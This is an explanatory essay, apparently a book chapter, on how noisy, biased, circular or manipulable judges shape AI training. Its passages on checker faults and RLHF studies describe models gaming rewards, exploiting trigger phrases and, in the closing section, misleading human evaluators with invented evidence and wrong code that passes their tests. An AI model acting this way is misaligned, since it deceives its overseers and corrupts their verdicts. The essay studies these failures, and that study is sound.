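Let p be the share of bad answers. Good answers receive an average score equal to the judge's acceptance rate for good answers, and bad ones receive the acceptance rate for bad answers, so the gap between them is J. Division by the standard deviation, σ, makes it J/σ. With a learning rate η, Rad and colleagues obtain

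dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

The factor p(1 − p) enters twice, first because comparing good and bad answers requires both kinds in the group, so the push on the model weakens when either becomes rare. It enters again because a push of a given size changes a probability less when that probability is already close to 0 or 1.

Every factor on the right-hand side except J is positive when p is strictly between 0 and 1, so p keeps falling towards zero if J is positive and keeps rising towards one if J is negative. At p = 0.5, a perfect judge lowers p at a rate of 0.125η, and the judge with J = 0.5 lowers it at about 0.063η. The judge with J = −0.05 raises it at about 0.006η.

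In the overrated Go position, biased labels left the value estimate permanently wrong because a value estimate has to match a number. Here the model only has to choose between answers. If good answers score 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.3, both averages differ from the correct 1 and 0, but the model still scores highest by giving only good answers, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate".

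Their result requires that the model already produce a good answer now and then, because training can't make an answer more frequent if the model never gives it. The slowdown also gets worse near the end of training. Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, but by their formulas the remaining share of bad answers eventually falls as 1/t² with a perfect judge and only as 1/t with one who sometimes rejects good answers, where t is training time. Cutting a small remaining share to a hundredth of its size then means training for ten times as long with the perfect judge and a hundred times as long with the other.

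Developers also often penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J leaves the model giving more bad answers at that point. So random error does affect where training ends when developers use this penalty.

### The coding experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to write Python programs using 10,239 problems. They treated unit test results as the truth and reversed them at random, at chosen rates, before the model received its score. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 training steps.

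Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. Training with correct verdicts raised this rate to 20.8%. The rate reached 18.6% at J = 0.7, and either 14.6% or 16.0% at J = 0.3, depending on which kind of error was more common. At J = 0 it was 13.4%, almost unchanged from before training. At J = −0.1, where the judge was slightly worse than chance, it fell to 0.16%, so the model lost nearly all of its initial ability.

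The direction of learning matched the theory. The noisy runs all stopped after two passes through the problems, so it is unclear whether they would eventually have caught up. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about the final level.

The two results at J = 0.3, 16.0% and 14.6%, came from judges with opposite errors. The first judge rejected 70% of the good programs and accepted no bad ones, while the second accepted every good program and 70% of the bad ones. The equation accounts for the difference through σ, which is about 0.19 for the strict judge and 0.44 for the lenient one when 87% of answers are bad. The predicted speed is therefore more than twice as high for the strict judge. When good programs are rare, an acceptance is much stronger evidence of success if the judge never accepts a bad one.

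Other experiments broadly support the claim that training can tolerate random error. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers. In one, a model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards were reversed for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But a different model in the same study collapsed when 30% were reversed, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only a delay. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, and that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

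Their evidence is about programs and AI judges, so it applies to human raters only by analogy. Still, if people's mistakes were random, a J of about 0.6 would be no reason to dismiss them as judges, because a developer could compensate by training for longer or asking more people.

### What averaging leaves behind

Asking more people helps only with the part of the error that they do not share. Suppose each rater's error on an answer has variance s², and the errors of any two raters have correlation r. The average of n verdicts then has an error whose variance contains n terms of size s² and n(n − 1) terms of size rs², all divided by n². That comes to

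s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

With r = 0, a hundred raters reduce the variance to 1% of what a single rater gives. With r = 0.2, five raters reduce it to 36% and a hundred to about 21%, and adding more never gets it below 20%. Each error can be treated as the sum of a part common to all the raters, which accounts for a share r of the variance, and a private part, which averaging removes.

Averaging several experts' ratings can make them much more reliable. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten experts rated each transcript of an AI counsellor talking to a simulated client. On four scales, the intraclass correlation was between 0.20 and 0.26 for a single expert and between 0.79 and 0.84 for averaged ratings. On a fifth, for how the counsellor handled a client's arguments against changing, it was 0.03 for a single expert and only 0.30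 for averaged ratings, probably because the simulated clients resisted so little that there was hardly anything to rate. The averaged figures are rough, since different experts rated different transcripts. Averaging also made the interpretation ratings acceptably reliable.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects people's preferences between chatbot replies that contain advertisements, is an even clearer case. The researchers split the judgements into random halves and worked out the preferences separately in each. The two sets of preferences matched with a reliability of about 0.97.

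These numbers show that another group of similar people would give nearly the same average. They can't show that the average is right, because a mistake that everyone makes increases agreement just as a shared insight does. If all the raters overrate long answers, those answers will score too high in both halves of the data, and the measured reliability will still be very high.

The common part can be measured for AI judges on questions with known answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. Putting n = 9 into the formula gives r ≈ 0.44. At that value, even an unlimited number of such judges would carry only as much information as about 2.3 independent ones.

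*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the errors these judges share. It tested seven AI models and two reward models on 150 pairs of answers, selected so that length, formatting or tone made the worse answer look attractive. In the 50 pairs with misleading formatting, only one of the nine chose the better answer more than half the time, with a score of 52%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 28%. A vote among judges like these would make the mistake more consistently than most of them do individually.

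For human raters on a value-laden task, r is harder to estimate because measuring shared error requires knowing the correct verdicts. The psychiatrists' average verdict would be stable if enough of them took part, but it might be a compromise that none of them would defend. A majority vote among people with different standards can also produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

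### A rare answer that the judge likes too much

Shared error limits how accurate a panel can be. It can do more harm in training, because training selects for whatever the judge accepts. The simplest example is expert iteration with a judge as the filter. In each round, the model writes many answers, the judge accepts some, and the developer retrains the model to give each kind of answer as often as it occurs among the accepted ones.

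Suppose 50% of the answers are good and the judge accepts 80% of them. Another 49% are plainly bad, and the judge accepts 20% of those. The last 1% are bad but persuasive, perhaps fluent summaries with an invented quotation that sounds just right, and the judge accepts 90% of them. Across all the bad answers, the acceptance rate is

(0.49 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.214

so J = 0.8 − 0.214 ≈ 0.59, close to the estimates for human raters above.

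Each round multiplies the share of every kind by its acceptance rate and rescales the shares to add up to 100%:

| Rounds completed | Good | Plainly bad | Persuasive but bad | J | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.59 | 51% |
| 1 | 78.9% | 19.3% | 1.8% | 0.54 | 69% |
| 4 | 96.5% | 0.4% | 3.1% | −0.03 | 80% |
| 20 | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.4% | −0.10 | 82% |
| 34 | 47.7% | 0.0% | 52.3% | −0.10 | 85% |

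Over the first four rounds of training, the plainly bad answers almost vanish and the good ones rise to 96.5%. But from the first round on, the ratio of persuasive bad answers to good ones grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 per round. The ratio starts at 0.02, so after n rounds it is 0.02 × 1.125ⁿ, which passes 1 at n = 34. From then on most of the answers are bad, and the judge accepts a larger share of answers than ever before.

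The judge is as likely to accept each kind of answer in round 34 as in round 1. J falls only because the remaining bad answers are the ones the judge is worst at recognising.

Rad and colleagues assume that the judge accepts all bad answers at the same rate, and the example drops this assumption. When they divide bad answers into several kinds, the judge accepts each kind equally often, and training spreads the remaining bad answers evenly among the kinds. In the example, training concentrates them in the most persuasive kind. Rad and colleagues' rule about the sign of J still holds from round to round, since the share of good answers rises while J is positive and falls once J is negative. They also say that a judge's error rates may drift during training, and leave the study of such drift to future work. The example mainly undermines their advice to measure J early, because a developer who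 did so here would find 0.59 and expect slow but steady success.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, openly state the assumption that error rates do not vary with the content of the answer. They add that real checkers can violate this, for instance when a stock phrase makes acceptance more likely. When a checker's error rates are known, they subtract the acceptance rate for bad answers from each score and divide by J, which makes the average score correct under their assumption. In the example, good answers would then average exactly 1, the correct value. Plainly bad answers would average −0.02, but persuasive bad answers would average 1.17, still higher than good ones. Cai and colleagues found that their corrections held up in tests with errors that departed from the model, but Gupta and Joshi point out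 that nobody has tested either correction against false acceptances that a model can learn to exploit.

A panel does not remove the problem either. If three people judge each answer independently, with the same acceptance rates, a majority accepts 89.6% of the good answers, 10.4% of the plainly bad ones and 97.2% of the persuasive ones. J starts at about 0.77 instead of 0.59, and the persuasive answers take over in round 49 instead of round 34.

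The numbers in this example were chosen to produce this result. If the judge accepted persuasive answers 79% of the time, the good answers would win in the end. The outcome depends on whether the model can produce some kind of bad answer that the judge accepts more often than good ones. This seems quite likely when the judge is evaluating summaries, since a good summary has to keep the awkward parts of the article and an invented one can leave them out. But this has to be tested, and the answer will differ between tasks.

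The developer could also stop after four rounds and have an excellent model. Karpathy described stopping early as normal practice with reward models, and it is a large part of why human feedback works as well as it does. But the acceptance rate rises throughout, so the developer cannot tell from the judge's verdicts when to stop. And a process that has to stop after four rounds cannot keep improving as AlphaGo Zero did over 4.9 million games. Making the persuasive answers rarer at the start does not delay the problem for long. If they began at one in a million, they would overtake the good ones in round 112, provided the model wrote enough answers to include some persuasive ones.

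### Experiments with planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors of this kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small language models to do sums with decimals, which a program can check exactly, and deliberately added faults to the checking program. Random faults delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues predict. A fault that rejected correct answers in a particular format also delayed learning but did not prevent it, because the models learned to avoid that format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only caused a longer delay, during which one model learned to reply in Chinese.

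Faults that accepted wrong answers did more lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi report 85.6% accuracy with a correct checker. When the checker passed any reply containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and stopped improving, and accuracy was 64.3%. When the trigger was "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%. Replies that began with "Certainly" usually still did the sum properly, while the "python" replies contained code that the model could not run, followed by an arbitrary number.

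The overall error rate did not predict the outcome. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the true one on either side, and the model stopped improving at a mediocre level. Egashira and colleagues then had the checker accept wrong answers on only one side. It made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the results were worse, apparently because the remaining mistakes all pushed the model in the same direction.

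One of their findings counts against the persuasive-answer example. Phrases that were rare at first and went with wrong answers mostly disappeared, even though the checker always accepted them. This is probably because the checker also accepted every correct answer, so a wrong answer with the right phrase had no advantage over a correct one. In the example, persuasive answers win because the judge rejects a fifth of the good answers but only a tenth of the persuasive ones. A judge who is strict with good work therefore gives flattering work an advantage, and such strictness is fairly common among human experts.

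Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct checker at one step in ten was enough to turn most of the plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. This remedy can work when a correct checker exists but is expensive to use, but there is no correct checker for whether a summary is fair.

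### When the system also writes the tasks

In all these cases someone else supplied the questions. A system that improves without limit would need a steady supply of new ones. AlphaGo Zero got them automatically, because each game led to new positions. A language model has to write its own, so errors can enter through the questions as well as the verdicts.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied this with one small language model in two roles. The proposer writes a short Python program with an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails. A gate between the roles runs each program twice and admits it to the training pool only if it works and prints the same thing both times.

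Pu and colleagues varied the rewards. They scored the solver either against the program's real output or by *agreement*, meaning the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. To decide whether the solver had failed, they used either the real output or the output that the proposer itself had claimed. They also repeated everything in a tiny language of 15 operators, in which every valid expression has exactly one whole number as its value. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the tiny language. The seven configurations ended as follows:

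| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real output | real output | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| real output | agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| claimed output | agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| real output | real output | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| claimed output | real output | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| real output | agreement | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
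| claimed output | agreement | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, the solver learned Python almost as well from agreement with itself as from the real outputs. With the gate off, the solver's performance fell to almost nothing in every Python run, even when its reward came from running the program. The proposer had begun to write programs whose output changed from one run to the next, so the real output was no longer a fixed target. This could not happen in the tiny language, where solvers trained on real outputs stayed near their starting level.

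The solvers trained on agreement failed differently. Attempts agree most easily when they all settle on a stock answer, right or wrong, and faulty tasks made this even easier. Faulty tasks therefore earned higher rewards than sound ones, so the reward made the damage worse instead of filtering those tasks out.

Pu and colleagues then opened the gate gradually, using claimed outputs and agreement as the rewards. At a leak rate of 0.20, accuracy on the task that the model had trained on was 0.651, close to the 0.674 achieved with the strict gate. At a leak rate of 0.40, it was 0.004. The failure took longer to show in the average over a wider set of tests, which fell below its starting value of 0.316 only at a leak rate of 0.70, and then only to 0.305. Timing may matter too. A leak of 0.05 from the beginning barely reduced accuracy, but the same leak introduced after 150 strict steps left accuracy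 at 0.481, compared with 0.686 without it. More runs might explain this odd contrast.

These thresholds are leak rates, where the leak rate is the chance that a program that failed the test enters the training pool anyway. It measures which tasks the system trains on, not how often a judge gets an answer wrong, and in these runs the solver's reward never depended on the correct answer. Pu and colleagues treat the gate as a classifier with J = 1 minus the leak rate. They observe that training collapsed at a leak rate of 0.40, when J was still 0.6, far above the zero at which Rad and colleagues place the boundary. This does not refute the result of Rad and colleagues, because they assume a fixed set of sound problems.

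A good judge of answers would not be enough for self-play on open tasks. Questions that have no definite answer also have to be filtered out, and for Python a computer can do this by running each program twice and comparing the outputs. If a model asks itself for a fair summary of a bitter family dispute, running code cannot show whether the request has one good answer, several or none, so deciding whether to train on it requires another human verdict.

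## Inconsistent verdicts and the missing winner

The calculations about random and systematic error were based on the assumption that every comparison has a right answer, but verdicts can also be inconsistent. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, none of the three answers is best, and more comparisons would only confirm the cycle. This can happen because of how one person chooses, how a developer asks the question, or differences in what people want.

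### One person's choices

A person who follows a sensible rule can still have preferences that form a cycle. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that the tests are imprecise. If two applicants are within 3 IQ points, the employer picks the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and six, four and two years of experience. The first beats the second on experience, the second beats the third on experience, and the third beats the first on intelligence. A rater who ignores small differences in accuracy between two summaries and picks the better-written one follows the same kind of rule.

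Tversky tested for circular preferences with five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Cards showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences were hard to see. Eight of 18 students showed signs of circular preferences in a first session and came back for five more, in which they chose between each pair 20 times. Six of the eight had circular preferences, and for five of them the pattern was statistically significant. One student took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5 gamble over the $4 one only 15% of the time.

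In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants. None of the 15 in the final session noticed that their choices were circular, and a few flatly denied it. One said he must have made a mistake somewhere, but when he heard the rule explained, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

Tversky had picked students who were prone to circular choices and designed the options to produce them, so his results do not show how common such choices are. Later researchers questioned whether they were circular at all. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe an academic who meets a student three times a week and always picks the nearer of two places. On Mondays she teaches where the distances rank the places A, B, C, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over the term she picks A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three,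 and C over A two times in three, although she is consistent every day. Someone who switches between ordinary rankings in this way has to satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

and she just does, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and to many other studies, they found violations about as often as chance would produce them.

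Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to separate preferences from noise, since people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Where this method revealed people's preferences over a cycle of options, those preferences were circular in 19% of cycles in one dataset and 14% in another. So some people do have circular preferences, though less often than their raw choices suggest.

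Which explanation is right makes little difference for training, because a reward model that receives the academic's choices without her timetable still has to fit circular data.

AI judges, which developers often use in place of people, also give circular verdicts. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found them in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In the dilemmas about whom to sacrifice in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), one model preferred a male athlete to a male executive and the executive to an old woman, but strongly preferred the old woman to the athlete. Such circular preferences remained statistically significant in every combination of model and dataset after the researchers controlled for the order and labelling of the options.

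### How the question changes the verdict

People often choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the long shot. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that circular preferences could not adequately explain this. The main cause was the change of question. People give more weight to the size of the prize when they name a price than when they choose.

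Developers face the same difficulty when they collect ratings. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, either one at a time or in pairs. The two sets of scores conflicted in 58% of 500 comparisons, probably because annotators attended to different qualities in each format. Wording may also affect ratings. In a small survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts, with each pair saying the same thing in different words. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points out of 100, but the shift was significant for only one pair. Only about 13% of the participants shifted by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average, so the survey is weak evidence.

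*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) points out that standard training assumes verdicts from different annotators, framings and contexts are interchangeable. If they are not, the developer's choice of question becomes part of the standard. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) similarly concludes that feedback reflects the interface as well as people's underlying preferences. By contrast, the score of a Go game is the same whether the scorer counts Black's points or White's first.

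### Three judges and no winner

A group can produce a circle even if each member has a fixed ranking and nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three judges with different priorities read three answers to a request for advice:

| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

The first and third judges prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Whichever answer the developer picks, two of the three judges prefer the same alternative to it. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. The psychiatrists who scored AI replies according to different clinical philosophies could easily disagree in this way.

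Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, studied how often majority preferences form a circle. With three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce one. If at least three judges rank the answers at random, the chance that some of the answers form a circle approaches certainty exponentially as the number of answers grows. This also holds when some answers tend to rank higher than others, as long as their advantage stays within fixed limits.

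Real raters don't rank at random, and most will put a plainly bad answer last. A circle among mediocre answers also does no harm if another answer beats all the rest. But under the same assumptions of random ranking, the chance that such a winner exists shrinks towards zero too, though more slowly. With three raters, it roughly halves each time the number of answers quadruples.

### What one score per answer hides

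Most reward models use the formula that Christiano and colleagues applied to their video clips, known as the Bradley-Terry model. For two answers with scores R_A and R_B, it can be written as

ln( P(A over B) / P(B over A) ) = R_A − R_B

The score differences around a circle always add up to zero: (R_A − R_B) + (R_B − R_C) + (R_C − R_A) = 0. To fit the three judges' verdicts, each difference would have to be ln 2, or about 0.69, and the sum would have to be 2.08, which is impossible. A different formula would not help, because Liu and colleagues proved that a single score per answer can match the majority's verdicts only if those verdicts contain no circle.

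A training program will still find the best-fitting scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by *Borda count*, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the others. Here each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three have a Borda count of one half. The reward model therefore gives them the same score and predicts an even split in every comparison, although the real split is two to one. It would learn the same scores from judges who tossed coins, so a developer looking at the scores would conclude that the answers are equally good and miss that every judge has a clear favourite.

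The scores become more misleading if some comparisons are missing. Suppose the judges compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The scores can then fit the data perfectly, with A ahead of B by ln 2 and B ahead of C by ln 2. The model predicts that people prefer A to C 80% of the time, but only a third do. Training against these scores produces a system that always answers A. If the missing comparison had been A with B, training on the same judges' preferences would have produced a system that always answers B.

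### Circles in games

Games can have circular results too, as in rock paper scissors. In Go, KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained, and that adversary beats KataGo. Self-play works in Go despite this, so one could argue that circular verdicts need not prevent it elsewhere.

Strategies or players in a game can form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but each match still has a definite winner under the rules. In Go, a circle is also a sign of mistakes. Go has no chance and no hidden information, so perfect play exists, and a perfect player would never lose a match in which each player takes Black and White equally often, so a program can leave the circle by improving.

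With the three judges, the circle is in the terminal check itself. Suppose a developer copied AlphaGo Zero's test for new versions and replaced the current model whenever the judges preferred the new one's answers more than 55% of the time. A model that always answers A would be replaced by one that always answers C, then by one that always answers B, and then by one that always answers A again. Each new version would win 67% of the votes, yet after three replacements the developer would be back at the start. The developer could not fix this by correcting the judges' mistakes, because they would not have made any.

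When verdicts also shift with the framing, even a single match has no settled result. It would be like playing rock-paper-scissors under a rule that changes with the wording of the question "Who won?"

### Training towards an equilibrium

The best reply is that a two-to-one vote is a definite result. A developer can treat the answers as moves in a game, let the vote decide each match, and look for the best way to play. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a training method. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers together and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The preference model can represent circular preferences because it doesn't have to score each answer separately.

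During training, the current policy writes one answer and an opponent writes another. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the one that training started from. The policy's reward is the preference model's estimate that people prefer its answer. The aim is to find the policy

π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

that does best against its most dangerous opponent. If both players use such a policy, neither can gain by changing, which is a *Nash equilibrium*.

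In the three-judge example, a policy that always answers A loses two thirds of the votes to one that always answers C, and no other single answer is safe either. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. Against it, any answer an opponent chooses meets itself, an answer it beats and an answer it loses to equally often, and so wins

(1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 1/2

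of the votes. No opponent can do better.

The method does not impose a ranking that the judges never gave, and it has a stable solution even when repeated replacement would cycle forever. A preference model also depends much less on which pairs the developer collected, though its predictions for pairs unlike any in its data are still guesses.

Later work has mostly improved the training. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that simple self-play on preferences may be unstable, added a stabilising step, and proved that the policy then converges. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applied the approach to diffusion models, which are mostly used to generate images. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) split each preference into an ordinary score and a circular part, and trained mainly on the score before bringing in the circular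 part. For the three judges, the scores would all be equal and the circular part would contain all the preferences. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the resulting model improved on the baselines by amounts such as 1.23%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that single scores already capture most of what that test measures.

The equilibrium still depends on who the judges are. The following figures come from changing only the share of people who hold each ranking. They leave out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which would make the changes more gradual.

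| Rank A, B, C | Rank B, C, A | Rank C, A, B | Highest fitted score | Equilibrium gives A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | three-way tie | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | A | 40% / 20% / 40% |
| 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% | A | 49% / 2% / 49% |
| 51% | 24.5% | 24.5% | A | 100% / 0% / 0% |

Munos and colleagues consider it an advantage that the equilibrium shifts smoothly when three groups of people are nearly equal, whereas training on scores jumps from one answer to another. The shift is smooth near the top of the table, but between the last two rows A goes from about half of the answers to all of them because 2% of the judges have changed. Liu and colleagues proved that the equilibrium mixes answers only if no answer beats every other by a majority. If one does, even with 51% of the votes each time, the trained system gives only that answer, and the answers the other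 49% preferred never appear.

It is also unclear whether people want a mixture. Someone who asks for advice gets one of three answers at random, regardless of which judge they resemble. A developer who thinks another mixture would be fairer cannot simply use the game to reach it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that no smooth, learnable way of turning pairwise preferences into payoffs can generally guarantee that a chosen target policy is the only equilibrium.

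Most importantly, the equilibrium reproduces the judges' mistakes. If two of the three judges prefer a summary with an invented quotation to every alternative, that summary wins every match, and the equilibrium policy always gives it. A Go program at equilibrium would play perfectly, but a program at equilibrium in the preference game writes answers that these judges would not vote down in favour of anything else. This gives no reason to expect answers better than the judges can recognise, though it may be a sensible way to settle a disagreement.

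### Whose preferences the scores combine

Most developers still train on single scores, so the Borda count hides disagreements between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. This would include the academic's timetable.

In the main example used by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on college admissions, and asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of customers lose 1 unit of usefulness from reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 20 units.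 The average effect is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = +3.2 units, but four in five comparisons favour leaving the grant out. Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not by how much, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ordering by average benefit. They add that giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky, because a system might end up serving whoever holds the most extreme views.

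The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the second row of the table, where 40% of judges rank A, B, C, the average win rates are 55% for A, 50% for B and 45% for C, so training favours A. This is the worst result for the 30% who rank B, C, A. If they claim to prefer C to B, C's rate rises to 60%, B's falls to 35%, and training favours C, which they prefer to A. Nash learning does not prevent this, because C would then beat both rivals with 60% of the votes and the equilibrium policy would always answer C. Raters may not be this calculating, but *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* mentions earlier findings that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they think their answers will shape a learning system.

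Siththaranjan and colleagues also examined a public dataset in which some raters picked the more helpful of two chatbot replies and others picked the less harmful one. They tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A model trained only on the helpfulness verdicts scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. A model trained only on the harmlessness verdicts did so for 3.7%, but was no better than chance at recognising helpful replies to ordinary prompts. A model trained on both sets scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of the jailbreaks, because its single score mixed the two standards with no record of which one each verdict followed.

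Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or used different standards, and the developer can look into why. The developer can also judge each reply by the bottom of its range, the score that only 1% of the predicted scores fall below. With one version of the method, this reduced the jailbreak failure rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without making the model worse at recognising helpful replies. Using the bottom of the range lets the most critical verdicts decide. That seems right for a request to build a weapon, but wrong for the Pell Grant, where the critical verdicts come from people who don't need the money. The developer can't determine from the range which of the two cases applies.

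## Verdicts that depend on the system being judged

The wording of an answer can change a verdict, just as the wording of a developer's question can, and the system being trained writes the answers. The raters in the examples so far were sometimes noisy, biased or divided, but they judged the same way throughout training. Real raters can change how they judge because they read what the system writes, and ordinary users may talk to it every day for months. A *policy-dependent verdict* is one whose reliability or standard changes with the behaviour of the system being trained.

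In Go, the result depends only on the final board. A person's verdict depends on the outcome being judged and also on the judge's state, including what they know, how tired they are and what they want. What the system tells the judge can change that state, so the system can raise its reward by influencing the judge as well as by changing the outcome.

A rater may not notice that a summary contains an invented quotation. In that case h stays the same, and the system has found an output that this judge misreads, as in the persuasive-answer calculation, where J fell only because the mix of answers changed. If the rater does notice and asks the chatbot about the quotation, the chatbot may talk them out of their doubts. The system has then changed h within one exchange. A rater who reads colourful summaries for a year may also come to find accurate ones dull. This changes h for much longer, and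 with it the standard the rater applies to every summary.

These problems need different remedies. A colleague who reads the summary without the conversation might catch what the persuaded rater let through, but would miss anything they both tend to misread. If the rater's wants have changed, the developer can only appeal to what the rater used to want, and the rater may reply that they have since learned to appreciate good writing.

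### Opponents and judges

Suppose a developer trained a Go program entirely on games against people hired online, from complete beginners to experts. The program would learn which mistakes these people make and steer games towards those mistakes, rather than imitate the people or do what they wanted. It might use odd strategies that none of them would have thought of. Exploiting their mistakes would not be cheating, because finding an opponent's weaknesses is a large part of being good at Go.

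The hired players would have little control over how the program plays. If they wanted it to play cautiously, they would have to wait until it did so and then lose on purpose. Losing on purpose would make no difference in a game that the program was about to win anyway.

Now suppose the developer asks the same people to watch pairs of games and pick the one they prefer. This immediately gives them control over how the program plays, since they can pick the more cautious game. But any flaws in their judgment are now flaws in the terminal check. If bold attacks impress them even when the attacks fail, the program will learn to make bold attacks that fail. The training method is the same in both cases, and it cannot distinguish a reward for outplaying an opponent from a reward for fooling a judge.

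Exploiting weak opponents can also produce narrow skill, as with the adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. That weakness becomes obvious as soon as the program plays a better opponent, whereas a program that has learned to fool its judges keeps winning their approval.

### Wrong answers that people approve

The best-known experiment on this with real people is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used tasks with known answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In a reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a Python program.

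The training reward imitated human judgement. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and the other on people's evaluations of arguments in this kind of task. For programs, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own.

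Then 35 people hired through a freelancing site judged the reading answers. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
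| Reading, evaluations of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row about half the answers were correct, so the error rates correspond to a fall in J from roughly 0.18 to 0.04, which leaves the evaluators almost useless as judges. They used their full three minutes both times, so the fall was not due to laziness. The trained model was better at inventing evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. Its programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

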